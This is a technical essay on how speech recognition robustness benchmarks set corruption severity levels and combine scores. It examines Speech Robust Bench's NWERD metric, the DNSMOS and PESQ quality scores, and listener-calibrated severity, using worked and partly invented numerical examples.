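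That finding doesn't mention tempo. If "speed" is meant in the strict sense, where pitch changes along with tempo, Canary's problem is probably the shifted frequencies more than the fast speech. Level 4 makes it possible to check, because doubling the speed is exactly the same as doubling the tempo and raising the pitch an octave. A recognizer that fails at double speed and at an octave up but handles double tempo has trouble with unusual voices, which could matter for children because their voices are higher.

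Training may explain part of the difference between recognizers. SpeechBrain's *Speech Augmentation* lists speed changes and clipping among the standard ways to vary training data, so a recognizer trained this way has already encountered corruptions used in the test. Whisper's developers did not use speed changes, but Shah and colleagues suspect that its training recordings included music and film soundtracks, in which effects are common.

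### Chorus, phaser, tremolo and tone controls

The remaining effects come from music production. Shah and colleagues apply them with SoX, a program for editing sound.

Chorus makes one voice sound like several. Speech Robust Bench adds two copies of the speech at 40% and 30% strength, the second 10 milliseconds after the first, and varies their delays slightly so that the pitch wavers. Only the delay changes with severity, as with the benchmark's echo corruption. At level 4, the copies arrive 90 and 100 milliseconds after the original, and a listener would probably hear them as an echo.

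A phaser mixes the sound with a copy delayed by a few milliseconds. The two cancel at certain frequencies, and because the delay keeps changing, these gaps sweep up and down through the voice. (The published table gives this dial in seconds, but in the SoX command it is a proportion.)

Tremolo repeatedly lowers and raises the volume, here 20 times a second. At full depth, the voice drops to silence in every cycle.

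Bass and treble boosts work like the tone controls on a home stereo, which usually stop at 10 or 12 decibels. The severity levels for bass start at 20 decibels and end at 50, and a 50-decibel boost multiplies the amplitude of the lowest frequencies by about 316. Boosts that large probably also clip the audio.

### Do effects belong among common corruptions?

Shah and colleagues point out that listeners cope with special effects. They also argue that digital media are full of these effects and that older benchmarks left them out. This is a good argument for testing a recognizer that writes subtitles, because films often make voices sound like loudspeakers, robots or ghosts, and short online videos are often sped up to save time. The argument is much weaker for telephone calls and dictation, where effects such as phasers are rare.

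The 2024 version of Shah and colleagues' benchmark classed noise and room acoustics as "common corruptions" and effects as "semantically irrelevant perturbations". The 2025 version dropped this distinction. Zhang and colleagues left chorus, phaser and tremolo out of MMCBench.

A rare corruption can still belong in a benchmark because it can show how a model handles unfamiliar damage, as with ImageNet-C's frosted glass. But if all corruptions are weighted equally, including it makes the average a worse estimate of everyday performance. If Whisper did learn from film soundtracks, its good results on special effects are weak evidence that it handles unfamiliar corruptions well.

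The weight given to effects depends on how a benchmark averages its results. Effects make up 11 of the 25 simulated corruptions in Speech Robust Bench that are not attacks, so a plain average over those 25 would give them 44% of the weight. Shah and colleagues instead average over nine categories of simulated and real speech, which gives effects one ninth of the weight, the same as environmental noise but still far too much for a call center.

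Removing the effects category changes little in the published ranking of English recognizers by average NWERD, the loss of accuracy divided by the estimated damage to the sound. In the top five, only Whisper medium and Parakeet CTC 1.1B change places, swapping third and fourth. Canary stays fifth, although its gap to Whisper large-v2 shrinks from 4.5 to 3.5.

Moderate changes of speed and tempo belong most clearly in a general benchmark, because people hear them in podcasts and online videos. Chorus, phaser, tremolo and the extreme tone controls would be more useful in a separate score for media subtitling. Telephone codecs and packet loss should replace them in the main average, because far more speech passes through phone networks than through these effects.

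## What a severity level means and how it is set

To include telephone codecs in a benchmark's main average, designers have to decide how bad "level 3" of a codec should be. GSM has no obvious setting that corresponds to an SNR of 10 dB or a reverberation time of one second. Designers have to make the same decision for every corruption, and their choices can change which recognizer scores best.

### Order, spacing and equality

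People read three different meanings into a level number:

- *Order*: level 3 of a corruption does more damage than level 2 of the same corruption.
- *Spacing*: the step from level 2 to level 3 adds as much damage as the step from level 1 to level 2.
- *Equality*: level 3 of one corruption does as much damage as level 3 of another.

Higher severity levels are usually harder to understand, just as speech at 0 dB is plainly harder to follow than the same speech at 10 dB. This order fails when a designer varies something that barely affects what people understand, as with the echo in Speech Robust Bench, which only arrives later at higher levels. *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* similarly tests small networks on six levels of "temporal shift", and reports that networks with a quantum-circuit layer have up to 22% lower Corruption Error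 than a plain one when the shift is severe. But moving a recording earlier or later doesn't change the voice, so a listener would do as well at the severe level as at the mild one unless the shift cuts something off.

Whether severity levels are evenly spaced depends on the unit. SNRs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB are evenly spaced in decibels, but the noise power grows tenfold at each step, and a strong recognizer may lose almost no accuracy until the last one. This matters little if readers treat the levels as ranks, but it misleads anyone who compares the slopes of two lines on a chart with the levels plotted as 1 to 4.

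Equality is the hardest of the three to justify, and every average over corruptions relies on it. Take two invented recognizers. Over four levels of noise, A loses an average of 2 points of WER and B loses 5. Reverberation affects them like this:

| RT60 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost by A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Points lost by B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

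If the four levels of reverberation run from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, A loses an average of 3.5 points to reverberation and B loses 1.5. Averaging these with the noise losses gives 2.75 points for A and 3.25 for B, so A wins. If the levels run from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds instead, the reverberation averages are 9.5 and 4.25, the overall losses are 5.75 and about 4.6, and B wins. Both sets of levels are in the right order and have equal steps of 0.2 seconds. The winner changes only because level 1 of reverberation is now harsher relative to level 1 of noise. A plain average does not correct for this, but dividing the scores by an estimate of difficulty can.

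### Four ways to choose the settings

The simplest method is to pick the mildest and harshest values of a physical parameter and divide the range between them into equal steps. Shah and colleagues' low-pass cutoffs (4,000, 2,833, 1,666 and 500 Hz) fit this pattern, with about 1,167 Hz between neighbors. Anyone can reproduce such levels without listeners or a reference recognizer, and a cutoff in hertz means the same thing in every laboratory.

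A parameter can have more than one sensible unit. People hear frequency in ratios, and the same three steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.7 when measured in octaves. Tay and colleagues use ratios for WildASR, where each level doubles the RT60 or the microphone distance. They call their severity levels "calibrated" but describe no calibration. Whichever unit a designer prefers, the two end points are still a matter of judgment, and they determined the winner in the example of A and B.

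Designers can also set severity levels by eye or ear. Hendrycks and Dietterich probably did this for ImageNet-C, although they state no rule. They show a picture of a frog under five levels of impulse noise and write that their corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing". They evidently did not choose the levels to equalize AlexNet's average error rates across corruptions, since the rate is 60.7% for JPEG compression and 82.0% for defocus blur.

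Judging severity by eye or ear is quick, works for corruptions with several parameters, such as fog, and catches absurd settings. With speech, however, designers usually know the sentence already. Someone who has just read a transcript will "hear" its words in noise that would make them unintelligible to a new listener, so designers are likely to make the harsh levels too harsh.

Severity can instead be set by measuring how much listeners understand. Audiologists have long used the speech reception threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at which a listener understands half the words. In a common version of the test, the SNR falls after each correctly repeated sentence and rises after each mistake, so it settles around the threshold. For young adults with normal hearing who hear simple sentences in steady noise, the threshold is typically several decibels below 0 dB. Most current speech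 benchmarks that set severity by SNR stop at 0 dB or higher, where these listeners would still understand more than half the words.

Setting severity by listener accuracy shows whether anyone could still produce the reference transcript, and it puts all corruptions in one unit, the share of words people catch. But it is the most expensive method, and the results depend on who listens and to what. Native speakers do better than learners, and predictable sentences are easier than lists of names. Listener accuracy also can't distinguish between levels that people find equally easy. For example, people might catch 99% of the words at both 20 and 10 dB, although some recognizers do much worse at 10 dB.

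The quickest way to match the severity of different corruptions is to compare the errors they cause in a reference recognizer. A designer could run one model at many settings of each corruption and keep the settings that give a WER of, say, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. This takes a few hours of computing and puts the levels in a range where at least one recognizer is failing.

But the match holds only for that model. In Speech Robust Bench, white noise is harder than environmental noise for Whisper large-v2 but easier for SpeechT5. A designer who used Whisper as the reference would make the white noise milder, which would widen the gap between the two noises for SpeechT5. The reference recognizer also gets the same WER under every corruption by construction, so the benchmark cannot reveal that model's weak points. Using the average error of several dissimilar recognizers would help with both problems,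 at least until a new kind of recognizer appeared.

For a benchmark that averages over corruptions, listener accuracy is the best of these options for setting harsh severity levels, because it is the only one that matches severity across corruptions using a measure independent of both the software and the models. For mild levels, physical units are less misleading.

### What six listeners confirmed in MRMAD

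The nearest thing to a perceptual check of such levels comes from a benchmark for a different purpose. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MRMAD*, test whether audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, can hear differences in sound quality. Their 8,400 multiple-choice questions cover speech, music and other sounds. They apply up to nine kinds of damage at three levels, which they call audible, medium and strong. These are some of the settings for speech:

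| Corruption | Dial | Audible | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | SNR | 10 to 15 dB | 0 to 5 dB | −10 to −5 dB |
| Low-pass filter | Highest frequency kept | 4,250–5,500 Hz | 2,250–3,000 Hz | 750–1,500 Hz |
| Band-pass filter | Width of the band relative to its center | 1.50–1.75 | 0.85–1.25 | 0.30–0.60 |
| MP3 compression | Bitrate | 32 kbit/s | 16 kbit/s | 8 kbit/s |
| Echo | Share of delayed sound in the mix | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.80–0.90 |

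The levels are probably in the right order, for several reasons. Li and colleagues first bring all the recordings to the same loudness. The program draws each setting at random from a range, but the ranges for different levels do not overlap, so the noisiest "audible" clip still has an SNR 5 dB higher than the least noisy "medium" one. For some corruptions, they also change only one setting between levels. The three echo versions of a clip have the same delays and differ only in how much delayed sound they contain, which avoids the flaw in Speech Robust Bench's echo levels.

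Li and colleagues changed some ranges for music and other sounds to try to keep each corruption's levels perceptually comparable across different kinds of audio. Sound effects, for example, get stronger reverberation than speech at the same level, because mild reverberation hardly changes how a short bang sounds. The adjustments don't make different corruptions, such as noise and MP3 compression, comparable at the same level, and Li and colleagues describe no listening experiment behind them.

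They did run a listening test afterwards, with three audio experts and three other people. After brief training, all six answered the same 168 questions. The split between the benchmark's three tasks implies 72 questions about identifying the damage, 72 about which of two clips was worse, and 24 about ranking three clips. In the ranking questions, listeners heard the audible, medium and strong versions of one clip in random order and chose from four rankings.

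Experts ranked the clips correctly 98.6% of the time and non-experts 87.5%. Each group had three people answering 24 questions, so the experts made one mistake in 72 answers and the non-experts made nine. Guessing would have produced about 54 mistakes per group.

This is good evidence that the severity levels are in the right order overall, but weak evidence for any single corruption. If the 24 questions follow the benchmark's mix of audio, only nine of them used speech. With nine types of corruption, that is about one speech question, and so six answers, per type. The levels are also far apart, so we could infer little from this test about a benchmark with five closely spaced levels.

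It is still unknown how far apart the levels sound, because a listener can rank three clips correctly whether the medium one sounds close to the strong one or close to the audible one. It is also unknown whether a level is equally severe across corruptions. Every ranking question compared versions of the same corruption, so nobody had to decide whether medium noise was worse than medium reverberation. Listeners also judged how damaged a clip was, which is a different task from writing down its words. The questions that included the clean original used only the strong level, so it is still unknown whether people can tell an "audible" clip from an undamaged one.

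Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 18 models in the study, ranked 17 of the same 24 triples correctly (70.8%), clearly worse than the non-experts. Li and colleagues collected their models before June 2026, and newer ones may do better, but a designer would still need to test a model against people on the relevant corruptions before using it to replace listeners.

### When one number moves several dials

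In the corrupted version of Speech Commands that Lamaakal and colleagues built for *SNAP-UQ*, a single severity level from 1 to 5 sets several parameters. As the level rises, the SNR falls within a range of 20 to 0 dB, the RT60 rises from 0.2 seconds, and the timing and pitch changes grow, up to 10% and two semitones respectively. The maximum RT60 is 0.8 seconds in one appendix and 1.0 in another. Lamaakal and colleagues do not say whether a clip can receive several types of corruption together, but their test sequences switch types every 200 clips, which suggests that each clip receives only one.

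If each clip gets a single corruption, giving different corruptions the same level number only assumes that they are equally severe. Level 4 groups noise at one SNR with rooms at one RT60 because each is about four fifths of the way up its range, and a pitch shift of nearly two semitones has to count as equally severe.

When a clip has several corruptions, the damage compounds. If a listener can make out 90% of the words with noise alone and 90% with reverberation alone, and the two act independently, the listener can make out 81% with both. At 70% each, the figure is 49%. Equal steps in the severity of each corruption therefore produce larger steps when the corruptions are combined, and if a recognizer fails at level 4, we can't tell which corruption was responsible.

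A combined severity scale can still make sense when its parameters change together in real life. As a person walks away from a phone, each doubling of the distance weakens the direct sound by 6 dB relative to both the background noise and the echoes. A scale with levels at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters would lower both ratios by 6 dB per level, and level 3 would mean a speaker 2 meters away. The numbers in *SNAP-UQ* don't correspond to a situation like this.

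Lamaakal and colleagues also arrange the levels in time, to measure how quickly a small device can detect that its model has become unreliable. Each test sequence begins with 2,000 clean clips, followed by 1,000 clips at each level from 1 to 5, with 100 clips of unrelated sounds between levels. The model's accuracy falls from 95.2% to 86.0% on the corrupted clips.

Severity only increases in these sequences, so its effect is hard to separate from that of time. A warning score that rose over time for an unrelated reason would still appear to track severity. The paper's own method computes each score from the current clip alone, so it cannot benefit from this, but a method that keeps a running average might. Shuffling the order of the levels, or letting conditions improve again halfway through, would show whether a score tracks severity or only time.

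### Levels that are drawn at random

Real noise rarely stays at one SNR. Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025) object in *DHAuDS* that most tests of self-adjusting audio models use one noise at one fixed level. They instead draw a new SNR and a new noise for each clip. Conditions stay the same within a clip, so the benchmark doesn't cover noise that changes mid-sentence, such as a bus driving past. It has seven groups of corruptions at two levels and tests the classification of spoken commands, human sounds such as coughs, city noises and recordings from coral reefs, but not transcription.

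A level that covers a range needs more care than a single setting, and here even the order is doubtful:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 6 to 7 dB | 5 to 7 dB |
| Recorded noise | 5 to 6 dB | 5 to 7 dB |
| Change of tempo, faster or slower | 4 to 6% | 8 to 12% |
| Change of pitch, up or down | 4 to 5 semitones | 5 to 7 semitones |

When signal-to-noise ratios are drawn in half-decibel steps with equal chances, recorded noise averages 5.5 dB at level 1 and 6 dB at level 2, so level 2 is slightly less noisy on average. Shao and colleagues use more types of noise at level 2, which may make up for this. Average accuracy over all seven groups falls a little from level 1 to level 2. For HuBERT, one of their three models, it falls from 92.6% to 90.8% on spoken commands. But that average also reflects the larger changes of tempo and pitch at level 2, so it does not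 show that level 2 is harder for recorded noise.

Shao and colleagues also compare fixed with varying conditions. The fixed condition is train station noise at 5 dB, and the varying one mixes noise from six places, including that station, at 5 to 7 dB. When the models adjust themselves to the test sounds, they improve less in the varying condition, and Shao and colleagues conclude that fixed conditions overstate robustness.

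The comparison doesn't quite support that. Before any adjustment, all three models did better in the varying condition on all three datasets, which is unsurprising because its SNR is never below 5 dB and usually above it. They therefore had less to gain from adjustment in that condition. After adjustment, the varying condition still had the higher score in six of the nine cases. A fair test would use the same noises and the same average SNR in both conditions and change only whether they vary.

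Even then, an average SNR would not determine how much a recognizer loses. Suppose it loses 0 points at 20 dB, 1 point at 10 dB and 14 points at 0 dB. If a third of the clips are at each SNR, the average is 10 dB but the loss is 5 points, compared with 1 point if every clip is at 10 dB. Because errors rise steeply at the noisy end, a wide range is harder than its midpoint, so a benchmark should publish the range along with the average.

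### Reporting the whole curve

A benchmark can avoid much of this by reporting the error at every strength it tests, with strength given in physical units. Tay and colleagues do so for one model, Qwen2-Audio, on English and Chinese read speech with increasing reverberation. They plot the WER over all recordings (for Chinese, the character error rate) and the 90th percentile of the per-recording error rates. The overall rate rises gradually and the 90th percentile rises faster, so some recordings are transcribed badly while the overall rate still looks acceptable.

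The strength at which the 90th-percentile curve begins to climb faster is what they call its elbow, and they suggest it as a limit for deployment. A company might refuse to transcribe recordings from rooms beyond that point, for instance. They find the elbow with knee-detection software. A common version of the calculation draws a straight line from the first point of the curve to the last and picks the point farthest below that line. Here it is with invented numbers:

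| RT60 | 0 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s | 1.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th-percentile WER | 10% | 14% | 22% | 40% | 90% |
| Straight line | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Gap | 0 | 16 | 28 | 30 | 0 |

The largest gap is at 1.2 seconds, so that is the elbow. But if the researchers had tested the same recognizer only up to 1.2 seconds, the line would run from 10% to 40%. The gaps at 0.4 and 0.8 seconds would then be 6 and 8 points, and the elbow would move to 0.8 seconds.

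For this reason, the elbow is useful for describing one curve but risky for comparing two studies. It also doesn't reflect how high the curve is. A recognizer with a 90th-percentile WER of 60% in every room has no elbow, but that is no reason to prefer it. Short recordings add some roughness to the curve, since the WER of a five-word command can only be a multiple of 20%.

A fixed limit would be easier to compare, such as the longest RT60 at which the 90th-percentile WER stays below 25%. Interpolating between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds in the table gives a limit of about 0.87 seconds, and testing at longer RT60s would not change it. This is similar to the audiologists' threshold, but for a recognizer instead of a human listener. The 25% cutoff is arbitrary, but it is visible to readers, who can choose another and find the new limit from the same curve.

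Curves need more test conditions than four levels do, though not necessarily more recordings. Researchers could draw a random SNR for each clip, much as Shao and colleagues do, record it, and fit one curve to all the results. Curves cannot provide a single score, because averaging a noise curve and a reverberation curve requires choosing a range for each, which again raises the problem of making severity equal across corruptions.

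### Matching noise and reverberation by ear

Suppose a designer does want matched levels, at which listeners catch 95%, 85%, 70% and 50% of the words. Steady noise has an obvious dial, the SNR. For reverberation, a good choice is C50, the ratio of early to late sound energy. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Bring clean recordings to the same loudness and prepare them at six or more strengths of each corruption.
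2. Have listeners write down what they hear. Nobody should hear the same sentence twice, because people remember it.
3. Calculate the share of words that listeners got right at each strength, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results.
4. Read off the strengths at which the curve passes through the four targets.

A standard choice for the curve is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-m)/s}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=m+s\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

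where $p$ is the share of words caught, $x$ is the setting in decibels, $m$ is the setting at which people catch half the words, and $s$ describes how gradually their accuracy falls. For illustration, let the listening test give $m=-6$ and $s=2$ for noise, and $m=-9$ and $s=2.5$ for reverberation. These four values are invented.

To picture the rooms, it helps to convert C50 to an RT60. For a microphone so far from the speaker that reflections dominate, and a room where sound dies away evenly,

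$$C_{50}\approx10\log_{10}\left(e^{0.69/\mathrm{RT60}}-1\right),$$

with the RT60 in seconds. The levels then come out as follows:

| Level | Words caught | SNR for noise | C50 for reverberation | Equivalent RT60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | −0.1 dB | −1.6 dB | 1.3 s |
| 2 | 85% | −2.5 dB | −4.7 dB | 2.4 s |
| 3 | 70% | −4.3 dB | −6.9 dB | 3.7 s |
| 4 | 50% | −6.0 dB | −9.0 dB | 5.8 s |

"Level 2" now means the same thing for both corruptions, and anyone can check this with new listeners. The first noise step is 2.4 dB and the last is 1.7 dB, so steps of equal size in decibels would not have met these targets.

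The table also shows that matching severity across corruptions can conflict with realism. A furnished living room has an RT60 of around half a second, and 2.4 seconds is more like a large church. With these numbers, no realistic room for a smart-speaker benchmark would match levels 2 to 4. The designer should leave those cells empty, since with milder rooms the two corruptions would no longer match in severity. An average over both corruptions could then use level 1 at most. Alternatively, the designer could measure listeners' accuracy in reverberation with a fixed amount of background noise, which is more realistic and would let ordinary rooms reach the harder levels.

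The milder levels are harder to place precisely. If the 1,000 scored words per setting are treated as independent, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. The noise curve changes by 12.5 points per decibel there, so the uncertainty is about 0.13 dB. At 95%, the standard error is only 0.7 points, but the curve is much flatter, so the uncertainty is 0.3 dB. The real uncertainty is larger in both places because recognizing one word in a sentence makes the others easier to recognize, so the words are not independent.

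The method does not work for conditions milder than level 1. On the invented curves, listeners catch more than 99% of the words both at an SNR of 10 dB and in a room with an RT60 of half a second, so their accuracy cannot show which setting is more severe. Older recognizers already make many extra mistakes in such conditions, and a human listener would find these mistakes the hardest to excuse. The designer should therefore publish the WER for each setting, with the setting given in its own units, and keep both out of the matched average.

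## Putting scores from different corruptions on one scale

A benchmark whose severity levels do not match can still correct for differences in difficulty when it combines the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich do this in the mCE by dividing each classifier's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's. Shah and colleagues divide the WERD by an estimate of how much each corruption worsens the sound, without using a reference recognizer. The same loss of accuracy therefore counts for more when the corruption is mild. They call the result normalized WER degradation (NWERD).

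### Two programs that predict listeners' ratings

The usual way to measure sound quality is to have people rate recordings from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) and average their ratings, which gives a mean opinion score. Shah and colleagues have far too many recordings for that, so they use two programs that predict the score.

DNSMOS is a small neural network that scores speech quality from the recording alone. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (*DNSMOS*, 2020) trained it at Microsoft to compare noise suppressors, the programs that clean up speech in video calls. They ran 600 noisy recordings through more than 200 suppressors and collected listeners' ratings for about 120,000 clips. Averaged for each suppressor, DNSMOS scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the listeners' ratings, compared with 0.78 for PESQ, the other program that Shah and colleagues use.

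That is a good result on the task DNSMOS was built for. The training clips included some reverberant rooms, but Reddy and colleagues left training on reverberation, codecs and network faults to future work. Chorus and tremolo are even less like a noise suppressor's output. DNSMOS also gives quiet clips lower scores by design, because listeners do, but volume may not affect a recognizer at all.

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) needs both the clean original and the damaged copy. According to Hollier, in *A new generation of perceptually based speech quality measurements*, it first brings both to the same loudness, filters them as a telephone handset would, and aligns them in time. It then passes both through a model of human hearing and computes the score from the differences that remain. Beerends, Hekstra and colleagues list coding distortions, transmission errors, noise, filtering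 and delay among the conditions it can handle.

PESQ was an international telephone standard until January 2024, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) deleted it as out of date and pointed users to a successor. Many researchers still use it. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found that different versions of PESQ can give significantly different scores, and they urged researchers to name the version they used. Shah and colleagues cite a Python package for PESQ but don't say whether they used its mode for telephone speech or the one for wider-band speech.

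### Reconstructing the formula

Higher ratings mean better sound, so Shah and colleagues multiply them by −1 to get a measure of damage. They then rescale each program's scores to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. If $q$ is a predicted rating, $\bar q$ the mean of all the ratings and $s_q$ their standard deviation, the damage score is

$$D=50-25\,\frac{q-\bar q}{s_q}.$$

$D$ is the average of its DNSMOS and PESQ versions where both exist. Real recordings of accented speech and parties have no clean original, which PESQ requires, so their $D$ uses DNSMOS only.

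The paper describes the division in words and gives no formula, but its published figures fit

$$\mathrm{NWERD}=100\times\frac{\mathrm{WERD}}{D}.$$

Canary's results show this:

| Condition | WERD | Damage score | 100 × WERD / score | Published NWERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accented Spanish | 205.0 | 29.3 | 699.7 | 699.9 |
| Accented English | 4.6 | 33.1 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Distant microphone, dinner parties | 55.6 | 102.2 | 54.4 | 45.7 (both) |
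| Distant microphone, meetings | 31.7 | 85.9 | 36.9 | 45.7 (both) |

The two distant-microphone results average 45.7, which matches the published figure. The small difference for accented Spanish is within rounding. Shah and colleagues write Canary's score there as "700%", but an NWERD is a number of percentage points divided by a position on a scale, not a percentage.

The published NWERD for white noise doesn't fit the damage scores. White noise raises Whisper large-v2's word error rate by an average of 3.5 points on audiobooks and 2.6 on TED talks, or about 3.05 overall. The highest damage score for white noise is 91.7, so the NWERD should be at least 3.3 unless noise improved the transcripts at some level, but the published figure is 2.9. Dividing by the DNSMOS scores alone, which go up to 119.6, could produce that figure, as well as the published figures for Canary and the wav2vec models.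 Shah and colleagues may have left PESQ out for this corruption.

### Strange scores in the published table

Here are some of the damage scores that serve as divisors:

| Setting | DNSMOS part | PESQ part | Listed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 23.1 | None | 23.1 |
| Treble boost, 10 dB | 20.8 | 2.1 | 12.4 |
| Pitch down a quarter octave | 39.6 | 85.9 | 61.8 |
| Second talker at equal loudness | 41.0 | 81.6 | 59.9 |
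| White noise, 10 dB SNR | 103.8 | 83.0 | 91.7 |
| White noise, 0 dB SNR | 119.6 | 66.0 | 82.7 |
| Echo, 125 ms | 40.6 | 71.3 | 54.9 |
| Echo, 1,000 ms | 36.5 | 67.9 | 51.4 |
| Computer-generated English | 17.1 | 83.6 | 50.3 |

Nine of the 100 settings have lower damage scores than clean speech, including a mild treble boost, the mildest resampling and a second talker at 30 dB. This happens mainly because clean speech has only a DNSMOS score, while the treble-boosted copy, for example, also has a very low PESQ score, which lowers its average. If a clean file were compared with itself, its PESQ score would be at most 2.1 and its average at most 12.6, about the same as for the treble boost.

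The white noise result is odder, because noise as loud as the speech gets a lower damage score than noise with a tenth of the power, while any listener would rank them the other way. DNSMOS puts the two levels in the right order, so the error comes from PESQ. One possible explanation is that the PESQ software returns no score when it can't find speech in a file, which would remove the worst recordings from the average. The listed averages also often differ from the midpoint of the two columns (for white noise at 0 dB, the midpoint would be 92.8), as they would if PESQ and DNSMOS had scored different numbers of files.

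The echo scores may well be right, because a longer delay doesn't make the echo louder.

PESQ fails most clearly on changes to pitch and speed. The smallest pitch shift, which lowers a voice by a quarter of an octave, gets a damage score of 85.9. That is slightly higher than the score for adding noise from the WHAM! collection as loud as the voice (85.4), and close to the highest score in the table (86.7).

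PESQ is poorly suited to changes of pitch and speed because it compares the corrupted copy with the original and needs the two to match. Raising a voice by a quarter of an octave moves a component at 200 Hz to about 238 Hz. PESQ counts both the missing sound at the old frequency and the added sound at the new one as damage, though a listener just hears a higher voice. Changing the speed causes a similar mismatch in time. At 1.25 times the normal speed, the sound 4 seconds into the copy comes from 5 seconds into the original, probably from a different word. Beerends, Schmidmer and colleagues, who developed PESQ's successor, list stretched and compressed speech among the distortions for which PESQ "was known to fail".

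Computer-generated English has the same problem in an extreme form. It scores as cleaner than the real recordings on DNSMOS, but PESQ compares it with a recording of a different person reading at a different pace. Computer-generated Spanish has no PESQ score, so its divisor is 30.7, compared with 50.3 for English. A loss of 10 points therefore adds 33 to the NWERD in Spanish and 20 in English.

A second talker as loud as the first counts as less damage than the small pitch shift. DNSMOS gives the mixture a fairly good rating because both voices are clear, which is reasonable for a measure of sound quality. But dividing by the low damage score then gives extra weight to errors that a listener might make too.

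### Dividing by a score without a real zero

Even if the predictions of listeners' ratings were perfect, the division would still be a problem because the damage scores have an arbitrary zero. Setting their mean to 50 and their standard deviation to 25 puts zero two standard deviations below the average damage. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, and the ratio is different in Fahrenheit.

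Shah and colleagues do not test other choices, but the effect follows from their published scores. Moving the mean adds the same amount to every score and changes nothing about the sound:

| Chosen mean | Mild resampling | Mild downward pitch shift | Weight of a point lost to resampling, relative to pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.9 | 111.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 (as published) | 14.9 | 61.8 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 51.8 | 10.6 |
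| 35 | −0.1 | 46.8 | Negative |

If the mean were set to 35, a recognizer would improve its score by making more mistakes on resampled speech. The method allows such a scale, although no one would publish it, and a mean of 50 is no more correct than 40 or 100.

The zero also moves when the benchmark changes. Adding ten harsh corruptions would alter the mean and spread of the ratings, which would change the divisor for every existing corruption. A recognizer's NWERD for background noise could then change even if its transcripts and the noise stayed the same. Human ratings have a related weakness. According to a draft test plan for speech codecs at the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, the other samples in a listening test influence what people call good or bad.

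Clean speech would be a more natural zero. Subtracting its score from all the others would make the divisor measure added damage, but the divisor would then be close to zero for mild settings. The mildest WHAM! noise scores 23.0, just below clean speech, so it would get a negative weight. ImageNet-C mostly avoids this problem by summing the errors over all five levels before dividing. Shah and colleagues could do the same with damage scores, but they would first need to give clean speech a PESQ score.

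### Does the division change the ranking?

For English, the nine main recognizers rank in the same order by NWERD as by a plain average. The table below compares the published NWERD with plain averages over the same nine categories, calculated from Shah and colleagues' results for each dataset. For the simulated categories, the plain averages use only LibriSpeech because the detailed results omit the Parakeet models' scores on TED talks.

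| Recognizer | Clean WER | Average WERD | Average WER | Published NWERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 9.2 | 13.1% | 13.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6% | 10.7 | 12.3% | 15.0 |
| Whisper medium | 3.9% | 11.0 | 14.9% | 15.4 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 2.0% | 11.2 | 13.2% | 15.9 |
| Canary 1B | 1.7% | 12.6 | 14.3% | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 1.8% | 21.6 | 23.4% | 33.5 |
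| HuBERT XL | 2.1% | 22.1 | 24.2% | 33.5 |
| Whisper base | 5.9% | 24.2 | 30.1% | 33.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | 28.1 | 31.1% | 42.4 |

WERD and NWERD rank the recognizers in the same order, apart from a tie, but total WER ranks them differently. Parakeet RNN-T makes the fewest mistakes overall, and Whisper large-v2 comes first only after subtracting its higher error rate on clean speech. Subtracting therefore affects the ranking here more than dividing does, even though dividing looks more questionable.

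The two scores rank the Spanish models differently, probably because of a misprint. Over the six categories with both scores, the multilingual model MMS is third by WERD (19.7, just behind a large wav2vec model at 18.8) and second by NWERD. Its listed loss of 37.1 points to white noise becomes an NWERD of only 9.3, which implies a divisor of about 400, while the other five models' figures imply divisors of around 100. If the true loss was about 10 points, MMS's average WERD would be 15.1, and both scores would give the same order.

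(The Spanish divisors for room acoustics don't match the published damage scores either. Canary's loss of 10.9 points becomes 36.3, which requires a divisor of about 30, although the lowest score for any room or echo is 39.4. The Spanish recordings may have had their own scores, which the paper doesn't list.)

One reason the order hardly changes is that two categories dominate both averages. Recordings of parties and meetings, made with near microphones in one category and distant ones in the other, account for 70% of Whisper large-v2's total WERD over the nine categories and 65% of its total NWERD. Dividing by the damage scores can't even out Whisper's losses much, because most conditions have damage scores between 20 and 100, while the losses range from less than 2 points to nearly 50. Leaving out the real recordings changes the order more. On LibriSpeech alone, Parakeet CTC overtakes Whisper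 medium, and wav2vec 2.0 large overtakes Whisper base.

The division that turns WERD into NWERD changes how conditions compare for a single recognizer. Canary's WERD is about twice as high with distant microphones as with near ones (43.7 against 21.4), but its NWERD is only a quarter higher (45.7 against 36.7). WERD is the better measure for deciding where to put a microphone.

### Runaway transcripts

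Canary's WER of about 208% on accented Spanish must come largely from inserted words. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100%, so Canary inserted at least about 108 words for every 100 spoken.

A small share of very bad transcripts can produce such a result. Suppose a recognizer gets stuck repeating a phrase on one in every 20 ten-word recordings, making 400 errors each time, and has a WER of 5% on the rest. Its overall WER is then about 205%. Shah and colleagues don't report how Canary's errors were distributed. The distribution matters because a product could detect and cut off an occasional loop but couldn't repair thousands of bad transcripts.

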